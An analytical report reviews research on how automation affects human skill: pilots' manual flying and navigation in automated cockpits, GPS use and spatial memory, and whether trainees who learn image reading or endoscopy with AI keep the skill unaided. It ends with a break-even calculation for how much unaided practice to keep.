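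In these experiments, volunteers count as overtrained if they practise until they make no errors and then do half as many trials again. A radiologist or pilot with 20 years in the job has gone so far beyond that point that the decay rates of newly trained people are a poor guide to how quickly the expert's skills fade.

Skill loss also depends on the type of task. People lost less skill at physical tasks (−0.75) than at cognitive ones (−1.15), a category in which Arthur and colleagues included perceiving information, solving problems and making decisions. They also expected people to lose skill faster at fixed sequences of steps, such as preflight checks, than at continuous activities, such as steering, but found the reverse. They suspected that this result reflected their sample of studies, in which most of the continuous tasks were also cognitive. A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing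 Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, supports that suspicion, since it linked both fixed sequences and heavier cognitive demands to greater loss.

The largest difference in the 1998 analysis depended on whether the test had changed. The average change was −0.94 when people took the same test in the same place, and −2.07 when something about the test was different. The second figure comes from only four data points, so its size is very uncertain, but the direction is consistent with research on memory, since familiar surroundings help people recall what they learned there.

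Testing for deskilling by switching off a machine also changes the working conditions of someone who uses it every day. Part of any drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar screen or routine, and it could disappear after a few cases. Tatel notes that people often do badly on their first attempt after a gap and then improve quickly, so studies that average over several attempts understate the initial loss. Whether the first attempt or the average matters more depends on the job. A pilot whose autopilot fails while landing has only the first attempt, while a doctor whose software fails can warm up over a morning's cases.

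In Tatel's analysis, skills also declined more slowly when people had even infrequent chances to perform the task during the gap. Automation usually leaves people some of these chances.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Pilots in an automated cockpit can practice their skills by switching the automation off now and then, and by following and checking what it does. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied whether this is enough to maintain those skills. They tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator at NASA.

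The pilots flew parts of a flight with different amounts of help. Sometimes the autopilot flew, sometimes they held the controls and followed a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer, and sometimes they flew on "raw data", reading the basic instruments and working out the corrections themselves. All 16 had trained to fly on raw data, but only two said they still practised it.

The pilots could still fly by hand on raw data. While arriving at the airport, they went off course in one of 48 assignments, missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet in five, and strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed in seven. With the autopilot on, they made four speed errors and one altitude error, and the differences were not statistically significant. They had more trouble with the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown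 conditions, they strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. A modern airliner has a flight management computer that stores the whole route, moves on to each new leg automatically and shows the plane's position on a map. The researchers took away this computer and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons and paper charts, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, and all but one flew to it. Later, four did not set the final course printed on the chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading when climbing away. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded.

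The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble periodically checking the chart, working out where they were and seeing what had to happen next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

The researchers then secretly disabled the automatic warnings and made instruments fail. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but the researchers saw only 11 check it against the other altimeters. The other five all drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did seven of the 11. When the heading indicator went wrong, 15 noticed and ten cross-checked.

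This result is probably the most relevant to image reading, because it separates noticing an odd reading from responding to it. The pilots still noticed the reading, but many then failed to look for a second piece of evidence or kept following the faulty dial. Radiologists make a similar kind of error when they look at a nodule for a long time and still dismiss it, although they may do so whether or not they have ever worked with a machine.

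Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same division in an experiment reported in 1971. They trained pilots to proficiency, then kept them from flying for four months. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost a good deal of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of steps and picture where the aircraft was.

Unlike the 1971 experiment, the 2014 one did not measure pilots' skills before the gap in practice. Nobody knows how well its 16 pilots would have navigated by beacon at the start of their careers, or how well pilots who had never used a flight management computer would have done in the same simulator. Some of the tests were also very hard for anyone. In one, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots came close to a stall. Disuse is a reasonable explanation for which tasks the pilots found difficult,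 but the experiment didn't measure a decline in skill.

Casner and colleagues also had an experimenter ask the pilots, about every two minutes, whether they were thinking about the flight or something else. The pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the automation was flying and about 7% when they flew on raw data. Those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors (correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who habitually stop following the computer lose the skills it replaces.

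That could be right, but the mind-wandering and the errors came from the same day in the simulator, and a distracted pilot can miss a heading whether or not their skills have faded. With only 16 people, a measured correlation of 0.56 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Other researchers have compared pilots who often fly by hand with pilots who don't. They used finer measures than Casner and colleagues did and found more signs of decay in manual control.

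Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator. Each flew an approach by hand with uneven engine thrust, followed by a missed approach. In the previous month they had flown between none and ten approaches by hand, three on average. Pilots who had flown more of these recent manual approaches tended to keep a steadier airspeed on the test approach (r = −0.44 between the number of manual approaches and the variation in speed, after allowing for total flying hours). Manual flying hours over their careers had no detectable relation to how accurately they tracked the intended path or speed, only to how smoothly they moved the controls.

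The thesis compared recent practice with about 74 measures and found 12 significant relations. Chance alone would produce about four, so some of the 12 are probably flukes. The relation with airspeed is too strong to dismiss as chance, since recent practice accounts for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on that measure.

It is harder to tell whether practice affects skill or the reverse. Pilots have some choice about when to switch the autopilot off, and Ebbatson acknowledges that their attitudes may affect how much they practise. Those who fly well by hand may enjoy it and do it more often.

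*Flying the Needles* (2016), a study by a German group, compared pilots whose schedules gave them different amounts of practice. A European airline's rostering department picked 126 pilots at random, so that keen volunteers could not skew the sample. About half flew short-haul and half long-haul. Each had to land in a simulator after the autopilot and flight director failed. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Whether a pilot flew short-haul or long-haul predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years since flight school.

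Figures on the same pilots, from Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, help to separate practice from age:

| Group | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30 | 6 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 43 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 50 | 24 | 3.5 |

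Short-haul captains are older than long-haul first officers and left flight school earlier, but they land about seven times as often. If age or time since training were the main cause of the difference in performance, the captains should have flown worse. The strong effect of the type of flying suggests that neither was the main cause. The aircraft is harder to rule out. Short-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A320 and long-haul pilots a simulated A340, which is several times heavier. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but nobody in the study flew both, so the aircraft could explain some of the difference.

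An earlier paper by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared only the two extreme groups. Seven of 27 long-haul captains broke the limits that a licence test sets for staying on the approach path, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. Chance could explain the difference between such small counts, but it can't easily explain why the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large. The two papers probably share many pilots, so they are not independent confirmations.

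These results conflict less with those of Casner and colleagues than they seem to. Casner's team counted only errors big enough to matter in operation, such as a full-scale deflection of the needle that shows the plane's position relative to its course, while the German team measured every small deviation. A pilot can get noticeably rusty by the German team's standard and still pass by Casner's, as most of the long-haul captains did.

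### Which parts are perceptual

A pilot flying on instruments has to look at the dials, decide whether to correct, and move the controls. Looking involves scanning the dials in a sensible order, seeing that a needle has moved and judging how fast it is moving. The simulator recorded only the combined result of all three steps, and none of these studies reported where the pilots looked. Casner and colleagues inferred from the small number of errors that instrument scanning had survived.

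In the German data, Haslbeck and colleagues sorted the pilots by how they held the vertical path down to the runway. Some corrected constantly, so the plane wavered around the ideal line, while others flew smoothly but stayed a little above or below it. Constant correction was the main strategy in 78% of the short-haul cases and 57% of the long-haul ones.

A pilot who flies slightly off the line may not have noticed the deviation, or may have noticed it and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the effort. Only the first would be a perceptual loss. The second resembles a change in the response criterion, which an instructor could probably fix by asking for tighter flying. We can't distinguish the two from the plane's position alone, just as we can't from a doctor's adenoma detection rate.

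Unlike most image readers, pilots also see every error on the needle within seconds, so each hand-flown approach gives them practice with feedback.

### Satellite navigation

People who follow spoken directions through a town often can't say afterwards how they got there. In *Wayfinding with a GPS-based mobile navigation system*, Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) had people walk unfamiliar routes with a GPS device, with a paper map, or after someone had shown them the way. Those with GPS walked further and stopped more often than the other two groups. They also drew less accurate sketch maps and were worse at pointing back to the start than people who had been shown the route.

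Those who used GPS never learned the route, so it would be wrong to call this deskilling. They might have learned it well the next day with the device switched off. To show that someone has lost the ability to navigate, a researcher has to test them without guidance in a new place, preferably more than once over several years.

In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers about their lifetime use of GPS and tested their spatial memory in virtual environments without it. Those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory. This could easily be reverse causation, since people who often get lost have good reason to use GPS.

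Dahmani and Bohbot therefore retested some of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. Heavy users also didn't rate their sense of direction as poor, which the researchers take as evidence that GPS use caused the decline rather than the reverse.

Only 13 people came back for the second test, though, so two or three unusual drivers could have produced the result. People's ratings of their own sense of direction are also an imperfect measure of it. And drivers whose memory had begun to decline for some other reason might have used GPS more often during those three years without thinking of themselves as bad navigators. The follow-up makes lasting harm more plausible than the first comparison did, but it is weak evidence for the confident claims people often make about GPS and the brain.

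### Directions that make people look

The evidence for a remedy is better, at least for remembering a route. Klaus Gramann and colleagues added landmarks to a navigation device's instructions without changing the guidance itself. A standard instruction is to turn right at the next intersection. The modified one also names a landmark there, such as a bookshop, and some versions add a detail about it. The driver still doesn't have to plan anything but has a reason to look at the street.

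In a driving simulator, people who heard navigation instructions that mentioned landmarks learned more about the route, although nobody had asked them to learn it. In *Landmark-based navigation instructions improve incidental spatial knowledge acquisition in real-world environments* (2021), Wunderlich and Gramann tested such instructions on a city route in three experiments, one using a video of the route and two in which people walked it. In each, people who had heard the landmark instructions did better than those given standard ones when they were later shown places and had to recall which way the route went. In the third experiment, the advantage was still there two weeks after the walk. Extra detail about the landmarks added little.

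The benefit therefore lasted after the guidance ended, but it was a benefit for one route. These experiments did not test whether months of landmark directions would make someone better at finding their way in a strange town. They are evidence that landmark directions help people learn a place, but only indirect evidence that they help people keep the ability to navigate.

### What carries over to image reading

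The decay rates are a poor guide to how perceptual skills fade. *Procedural skill retention and decay* covered only skills with a movement component, and Tatel excluded tests of recognition, which is most of what a radiologist does. The dissertation's list of tasks includes colonoscopy, but as a manual procedure. Arthur and colleagues wrote that perceptual skills were not their focus and suggested studying whether such skills fade at a different rate.

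The rates also describe people who had practised little or not at all since training. Image readers would come close to that only if software cleared most normal scans before anyone saw them. They would then get as little practice at reading normal scans as long-haul pilots get at landing.

The split between the pilots' skills may well carry over to image readers, though no one has tested this. If it does, readers who have worked with software for years would still spot an odd shadow when the software is off. They would be worse at the tasks the software had been handling, such as keeping track of which regions they have covered, going back for a second look, or comparing a doubtful spot with an earlier scan. This loss would not show up in a test that uses a single image with a single lesion, but would be more likely to show up in a test that uses complete cases and no on-screen prompts about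 where to look next.

The marks could also work more like landmark directions. A box gives a reader only a location, much as "turn right" gives a driver only a direction. A mark that also named the feature behind it, such as a spiky edge or a cluster of calcium, would give the reader something to find in the image. It is unknown whether readers would remember such features and find them later without the marks. A driver can usually see at once if a landmark is missing, but readers would have to check that the feature is really there, because software can attach a convincing description to a harmless spot.

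## How learners develop perceptual skill with a machine present

Pilots and drivers who stop practising have already acquired their skills, but a trainee who reads images with AI from the first day might never become skilled at reading them. How likely this is depends on how people learn to read images and which parts of that process the machine takes over.

### Learning from examples and feedback

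Perceptual learning is improvement through practice in detecting things or telling them apart. Much of what people learn this way is hard to put into words. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* points out that most people can tell a man's face from a woman's at a glance but can't list the cues they use. Yet radiology residents usually learn by rules. Their teachers seldom show them many examples of one condition in a row or tell them the right answer straight away.

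In perceptual training, the learner looks at an image, commits to an answer, sees the correct one and moves on to the next image. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) used this method to teach 90 people with no medical training to grade fat in the liver from ultrasound images. After 400 practice trials over four sessions, about an hour in total, their average error on new images had fallen by about 0.7 of a grade on a seven-point scale. Most of the improvement came in the first session, and they were still clearly worse than experts at the end. People learn easier tasks faster. In a hip-fracture experiment that Marris and colleagues describe, novices reached about 90% accuracy after two sessions, compared with 94% for radiologists and residents.

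Harder perceptual tasks can take much longer to learn. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* cites a study in which untrained people needed about 600 mammograms to recognise even obvious abnormalities better than chance.

Learners need examples varied enough to teach them to recognise the condition, not just memorise particular images. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, Sha, Toh and colleagues (2020) had novices decide which of two chest X-rays contained a tumour. Their improvement carried over to X-rays they had never seen, and did so about equally well whether they had practised on 30 images six times each or 60 images three times each. Extra variety may therefore add little beyond some point.

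Ordinary medical work is a poor source of this kind of practice, because feedback often comes late or never. A machine that gives an answer at once could provide that feedback. But if the answer appears before the learner has tried, the learner loses the chance to judge the case unaided.

### When help becomes a crutch

Salmoni, Schmidt and colleagues developed the guidance hypothesis in research on how people learn movements. According to the hypothesis, help on every attempt improves performance during practice but can weaken it after the help stops, because learners rely on the help and do not learn to notice their own errors. People who get help on only some attempts should therefore do better after the help stops, even if they do worse during practice.

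The evidence is divided on whether less frequent feedback helps people retain a skill. In *Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill*, gymnasts who received less frequent feedback retained the skill better. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* describes a balance experiment in which people received feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of attempts. Only the 67% group improved and kept the improvement, so reducing feedback helped only up to a point in that experiment. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* reports the opposite for an arm movement learned with sound feedback. After the sound was removed, people who had heard it on every attempt remembered the movement better than those who had heard it on half of their attempts.

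Applied to images, the hypothesis implies that the timing of a mark matters. A box that appears at the start shows the trainee where to look, so they practise judging a spot but not finding it. If the box appears after the trainee has committed to an answer, it gives them feedback on what they overlooked.

### Novices reading lung scans

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when learners lose the AI. The 576 participants were medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were new to radiology. After a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, they classified 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. Half of the scans showed cancer, and the AI classified 25 of the 30 correctly.

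In the first experiment, some trainees saw the AI's outline of the nodule, estimate of the probability of cancer and list of measurements during the workshop. They then classified the scans alone and got 71.0% right, compared with 67.8% for trainees who never had AI, a difference of about one scan in 30. The AI-trained group also found slightly fewer of the cancers, about 75% against 79%, though that could be chance. Signal detection formulas applied to these averages give a d′ of about 1.11 with AI training and 0.97 without, along with a stricter criterion for the AI-trained group. Training with the AI therefore seems to have slightly improved the trainees' ability and made them more cautious about calling a nodule cancerous.

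The second experiment produced a larger effect. One group had AI assistance for the first 15 scans and none for the last 15. On those last scans, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for trainees who had worked alone throughout. They found more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, so a change in how readily they called a scan cancerous can't explain the improvement.

A simple version of the guidance hypothesis predicts the opposite, since the AI's answer was on the screen during each of the first 15 attempts. He and colleagues point out that the scan also stayed in view, so trainees could connect the AI's answer with what they saw. The best performers also received prizes. Trainees disagreed with the AI on 76% of the cases it got wrong and 14% of those it got right, so they weren't just copying it.

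The unaided scans came straight after the aided ones, so it is unknown whether the advantage would have lasted a week. The comparison group also apparently received no feedback on its first 15 scans. The experiment therefore shows only that practice with AI is better than practice without feedback, which is a weak comparison.

He and colleagues also looked at whether trainees made the same mistakes, which matters where hospitals rely on second opinions. They combined the trainees' answers into three-person majority votes. If mistakes had been independent, groups taught with AI in the workshop would have been right 79.7% of the time, but they were actually right 73.3% of the time. This 6.4-point shortfall was slightly larger than the 5.1-point shortfall for trainees without AI. In contrast, having the AI during the first 15 scans roughly halved the shortfall on the remaining scans.

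### Six endoscopists after training

Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed doctors for much longer. Six endoscopists at one centre had each completed a training programme that required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with computer-aided detection and three without. The researchers then reviewed the records of each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training. The AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate of 35.5%, against 30.3% for the others. They also found flat, hard-to-see sessile lesions in 12.5% of patients, against 7.1% for the others.

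The confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, treats the 6,000 patients as the sample, but the training was given to doctors, and each group had only three. A thousand patients per doctor is enough to measure those six doctors' performance precisely, but six doctors provide very little information about how other trainees would respond to AI. There are 20 ways to assign six doctors to two groups of three, and two of them put the three best doctors in the same group. Even if AI training did nothing, this would happen 10% of the time.

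Ordinary differences between trainees could easily be this large. In one study that Orzeszko and colleagues cite, trainees' ADRs ranged from 14% to 36%. If doctors' true ADRs had a standard deviation of five points, for example, two random groups of three would differ by at least this much about one time in five. These groups were also not random, so the three who trained with AI may have been better from the start. The doctors had several different mentors, whose own detection rates tend to influence those of their trainees, and the researchers had no record of anyone's ADR during training.

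The AI-trained doctors also took longer to withdraw the camera, a median of nine minutes against eight, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of examinations. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to inspect the bowel carefully and that the habit lasted. If that is right, the doctors learned to search thoroughly more than they learned to recognize polyps, and a mentor who insisted on slow withdrawals might have achieved the same.

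The result is still evidence against the most pessimistic predictions, because these doctors learned with AI for hundreds of procedures and then did well without it. The less experienced endoscopists in Pedersen's study, who had some training before they used AI, neither clearly improved nor clearly declined afterwards.

### Other tests with the AI removed

The remaining trials are short and mostly small. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture*, tested 30 students twice, two weeks apart. In between, the AI group read another 100 X-rays with heatmaps over the suspected fractures. Their unaided accuracy rose by 9.2 points, compared with 2.8 in the other group, which did no extra reading. The larger gain could therefore have come from the practice and not the heatmaps. *Artificial Intelligence in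 Medical Education*, a review, contrasts this with a trial by Dao and colleagues on chest X-rays, which found no significant difference. Its students practised on only 15 cases, with a less accurate AI.

Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, gave two groups of dental students the same teacher, the same X-rays and the same hour of teaching. One group also saw the AI's coloured marks beside the plain images. The next day, without AI, the two groups scored almost the same. Both did slightly worse than before the lesson, so the lesson seems to have taught neither group much, and the trial is weak evidence on whether AI makes good teaching better or worse. The researchers credit AI training with faster reading because the AI group finished the final test three minutes sooner, but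 that group was already 2.6 minutes faster before the training.

The least favourable result comes from heart ultrasound, where the learner must move a probe to get a usable picture. Lau, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of traditional, artificial intelligence-assisted, and virtual reality training modalities*, randomly assigned 66 students to an hour of training with an instructor, an AI-guided device or a simulator, then tested them on a machine without AI. Half of the AI group took pictures good enough to interpret, compared with 82% of those who had an instructor. Three months later the figures were 19% and 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

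The researchers nevertheless concluded that AI training was no worse, because average scores for picture quality (13.4 and 15.8 out of 25) differed by less than the five points they had agreed to tolerate, which is a generous margin. However, the trial compared AI with a personal teacher, a much higher standard than practising alone.

| Study | Learners | Unaided result after AI training | Unaided result without AI training | When tested |
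|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, first experiment | Medical trainees, lung scans | 71.0% correct | 67.8% correct | Same session |
| He and colleagues, second experiment | Medical trainees, lung scans | 87.7% correct | 77.8% correct | Same session |
| Orzeszko and colleagues | Six endoscopists | ADR 35.5% | ADR 30.3% | First 1,000 colonoscopies after training |
| Cheng and colleagues | Medical students, hip fractures | Up 9.2 points | Up 2.8 points | A week after using AI |
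| Alkattan and colleagues | Dental students, tooth decay | 27.7 out of 60 | 27.4 out of 60 | Next day |
| Lau and colleagues | Medical students, heart ultrasound | 50% passed | 82% passed (instructor) | Same day |

Comparable trials in dermatology and pathology are hard to find, although Marris and colleagues cite successful perceptual training without AI in both.

### Better results while the AI is on

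Many studies cited as evidence about training never test learners without the AI after they have used it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on 150 chest X-rays, 50 without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with AI visible throughout. When AI was on request, they asked for it 70% of the time. Their errors shrank with AI, and their agreement with one another rose from 0.67 without it to 0.79 on request and 0.81 with constant help, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

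Despite its title, the study can't show upskilling or deskilling, because the residents took no unaided test afterwards. Agreement among the residents would rise even if they had learned nothing and were all just moving their scores towards the AI's.

The study by Savardi and colleagues contains some evidence on how residents handle the AI's mistakes. Experts had judged an error of up to two points acceptable on the 18-point scale. When the AI was wrong by between two and three points, the residents' errors increased with the AI's. When it was wrong by more than three, their errors levelled off at just under three points on average. Savardi and colleagues call this resilience. The residents did apparently resist the AI's least accurate scores, but their errors were still larger than the experts thought acceptable, and nobody measured how they would have scored the same X-rays without the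 AI.

Trials in other specialties have the same limitation, since they test learners while the AI is helping them. In *Use of a Deep-Learning Algorithm to Guide Novices*, operators scanning for injuries with ultrasound got acceptable images 84% of the time with AI guidance and 68% without. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether an algorithm helped trainees while they were using it. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled five trials and found that AI raised inexperienced doctors' adenoma detection rate by about seven points. They add that this does not establish that AI produces more competent independent endoscopists.

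*Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* shows how much readers' accuracy with AI can differ from their unaided accuracy. After 26 readers studied 3,000 ultrasound cases on their own, their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With the AI switched on, they reached 75.8%. The AI immediately added 4.6 points, more than the 3.2 gained from studying, but only studying improved the readers' own skill.

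### Four ways to teach with a machine

The most popular proposal is for trainees to read each case before seeing the AI's answer. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends this so that trainees compare their reasoning with the machine's. The residents in Savardi's study also preferred to get help after forming their own view. In clinical work, the drawback is that people who read first seldom revise their answers. This matters less in teaching, where the aim is to do better on the next case.

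A bigger problem is that the AI's answer may be wrong. With the lung software, a trainee who treated every output as the truth would have learned the wrong lesson from one scan in six. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* reports a journal review that calls adopting AI errors "mis-skilling". A teaching program could avoid this by using old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, taking the answer from the pathology report and using the AI's outline only to show the trainee where to look.

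The obvious experiment would give two groups the same cases and the same machine marks, but show the marks to one group before they attempt each case and to the other group afterwards. It would then test both groups without the machine weeks later. Nobody seems to have done this with medical images. Even simple feedback on performance is rare in studies of people working with AI. A meta-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025), included only ten studies that gave it, one of them on baggage X-rays.

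Fading, in which help becomes rarer as the learner improves, follows most directly from the guidance hypothesis. The second lung-scan experiment used an abrupt version, giving learners full help for 15 cases and then none. This worked, but no comparison group kept the AI throughout practice and then lost it, so we can't tell whether stopping early was the reason. The balance experiment suggests that teachers can also withdraw too much help.

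AI can also choose the cases and leave the reading to the trainee. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* describes teaching modules by Philip Kellman and colleagues that adjust to each learner's performance. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, brief adaptive training enabled novices to sense an abnormality quickly, as expert radiologists do. Wu suggests that software could search thousands of a trainee's past readings for patterns in the mistakes and supply cases to match. Choosing cases looks like the safest use of AI in training, because the learner still does all the searching and judging.

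Wu would also have trainees study cases that the AI got wrong. The process-plant experiment supports this, since people who had seen their aid fail in training later checked it more thoroughly. But in the lung-scan study, trainees who had learned with AI were no better than others at rejecting its wrong answers; both groups overruled it about two-thirds of the time. He and colleagues did find an advantage when they counted the AI as calling a case cancer only if it gave a probability of 95% or more. But by that standard, a cancer that the AI rated 80% likely counts as an AI error, and a trainee who simply believed that rating counts as having overruled it.

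### The case for never-skilling

Experienced radiologists can catch a machine's errors because they have seen thousands of normal and abnormal images, struggled with some and found out where they went wrong. Wu argues that if AI does the hard part from the beginning, trainees get fewer chances to struggle and may never build that judgement, a problem known as never-skilling. *AI In Dental Education*, a commentary, adds that a school could fail to notice this, because students who always have AI can pass every stage without being able to work alone.

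Very little of this rests on data about perceptual skill. Neither the commentary nor Wu offers any measurements. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed theory of how trainees fail to gain skills but leaves it for others to test. In the trials that removed the AI, learners who had trained with it mostly did as well as or better than those who had trained without it. They did clearly worse in only one comparison, with learners taught by a human.

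Evidence of harm comes mainly from studies of other kinds of learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who practised on 12 problems with AI later solved fewer problems alone, and gave up on more, than people who practised without it. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites similar results for school mathematics and programming, although physics students with a specially designed AI tutor learned more than their classmates.

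Image reading may be less vulnerable because the machine still leaves the learner a decision to make. A student can copy a finished solution without reading the problem, but a trainee shown a box on a scan still has to judge from the scan whether the box is right. This is He and colleagues' explanation for why their trainees learned. It is plausible, but it would fail for a trainee who was tired or hurried, or who had no prize to compete for.

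Training would also fail if software cleared the normal scans before the trainee saw them. In the experiment on novices' sense of abnormality, some of what they acquired depended on how well they had learned what normal looks like. The paper recommends teaching normal images before abnormal ones. None of these trials tested a machine that removes the normal images, and most lasted a few hours or less, whereas a radiologist trains for years.

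## How much unaided practice to keep and how to test for decline

People practising without the machine miss some targets that it would have caught. Accepting these misses makes sense only if someone will need the unaided skill later, and some doctors doubt that anyone will.

### Whether the skill is worth keeping

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would struggle with complications because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* that he now thinks the problem mostly solved itself, because 15 or 20 years later, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

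Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, also accepts losing some skills. In the Association of American Medical Colleges article *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, he admits that he no longer knows how to read a map and sees nothing wrong with that. But he still wants doctors to stay sharp, because AI tools are not always available.

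Chehade's example shows that a skill can become obsolete, but only because the new instruments became good enough to treat their own complications. The equivalent in image reading would be a second program that makes different errors from the first and runs on separate equipment. A hospital with that backup would have much less reason to keep people in practice. But Chehade was describing the eventual outcome, and until then some patients presumably still needed a surgeon who could operate the old way.

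Without such a backup, people have to cover for the machine when it is switched off. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that some health systems now design an AI tool's off switch before launching it. An off switch is of little use if the staff can't carry on without the tool. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the conference Tanner covered, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". Natali and colleagues describe the same worry about whole organisations, that they become fragile once nobody remembers how to work without AI.

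Cases the machine handles badly are probably more common than outages. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, 13% of patients were examined because of inflammatory bowel disease. Pedersen and colleagues warn that abnormal growths can look different in these patients and that the software may not have learned to detect them.

A machine's ability can also vary within a single examination. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes a study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients with AI guidance. Experts judged the images good enough to assess the size of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8% of patients. For the inferior vena cava, a large vein that leads into the heart, the figure was 57.5%. Someone who can scan only with the software's guidance has few other ways to get a usable view when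 the guidance doesn't produce one.

### Whether people catch what the machine misses

People also need the skill to catch the machine's errors, but that skill helps only if they and the machine miss different targets. Suppose a machine misses 10% of cancers and a reader misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, the reader will catch 80% of the cancers the machine misses, leaving 2% of all cancers undetected. If the reader misses every cancer that the machine misses, checking adds no detections, however good the reader is at finding the rest.

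The real overlap seems to lie between these extremes. In Alberdi and colleagues' experiment, unaided readers found nearly half of the cancers that the software had left unmarked, though they did much better on those it had marked correctly. In a test by Taib and colleagues, unaided readers found most of the cancers that a newer AI had missed, but the researchers had picked those cancers for the test, and the ones missed in a clinic might be harder to find.

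In both experiments, however, readers who could see the machine's output found far fewer of these cancers. Those in the newer experiment had shown six weeks earlier that they could find many of them, so they had probably not lost the skill. **Unaided practice can maintain a skill, but it can't make people use it while the machine is on.** A hospital that wants readers to catch machine errors also needs a display that lets them form their own judgement.

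People can also do harm by overruling a machine that is right. When the veterinary radiologists who read first disagreed with the AI, the AI was right about two-thirds of the time. Always siding with the radiologists would have lost more correct answers than it saved, but following the AI every time would still have been wrong in about a third of disagreements. Sending disagreements to another reader might save some of the correct answers lost under either rule, as long as that reader can judge the image unaided. If a machine were right in 99 of every 100 disagreements, human checking would be hard to justify as a way of catching errors.

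The kind of error also matters. AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, warns hospitals that AI may fail differently from older technology, for example by producing output that looks plausible but is clinically inappropriate. A reader has to know what the image shows to reject a plausible wrong answer.

### A break-even test

A simple calculation shows when unaided practice saves more targets than it costs. It pays when

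q·Δ < u·δ

q is the share of cases that people do unaided for practice, and Δ is the detection lost on those cases because the machine is off. u is the share of later cases in which people have no sound machine help because the machine is unavailable, wrong or handling a case beyond its capabilities. Practice cases do not count towards u. δ is the detection that practice preserves in the cases counted by u.

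Suppose that doctors do 10% of their colonoscopies unaided (q = 0.10), that working without AI lowers their detection rate by five percentage points (Δ = 0.05), and that practice preserves six points of their unaided rate (δ = 0.06). In 1,000 procedures, they make five fewer detections in the 100 practice cases. To make up those five at 0.06 each, they need about 83 later procedures without reliable AI help, so u must exceed about 8% for practice to increase total detections.

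Outages alone will rarely reach 8% of the time, which is about a month every year. The justification for practice therefore has to come mainly from patients for whom the machine is running but unreliable. The Norwegian patients with inflammatory bowel disease would be enough to justify it if the software didn't help with them and practice preserved six points of detection, but nobody has shown either.

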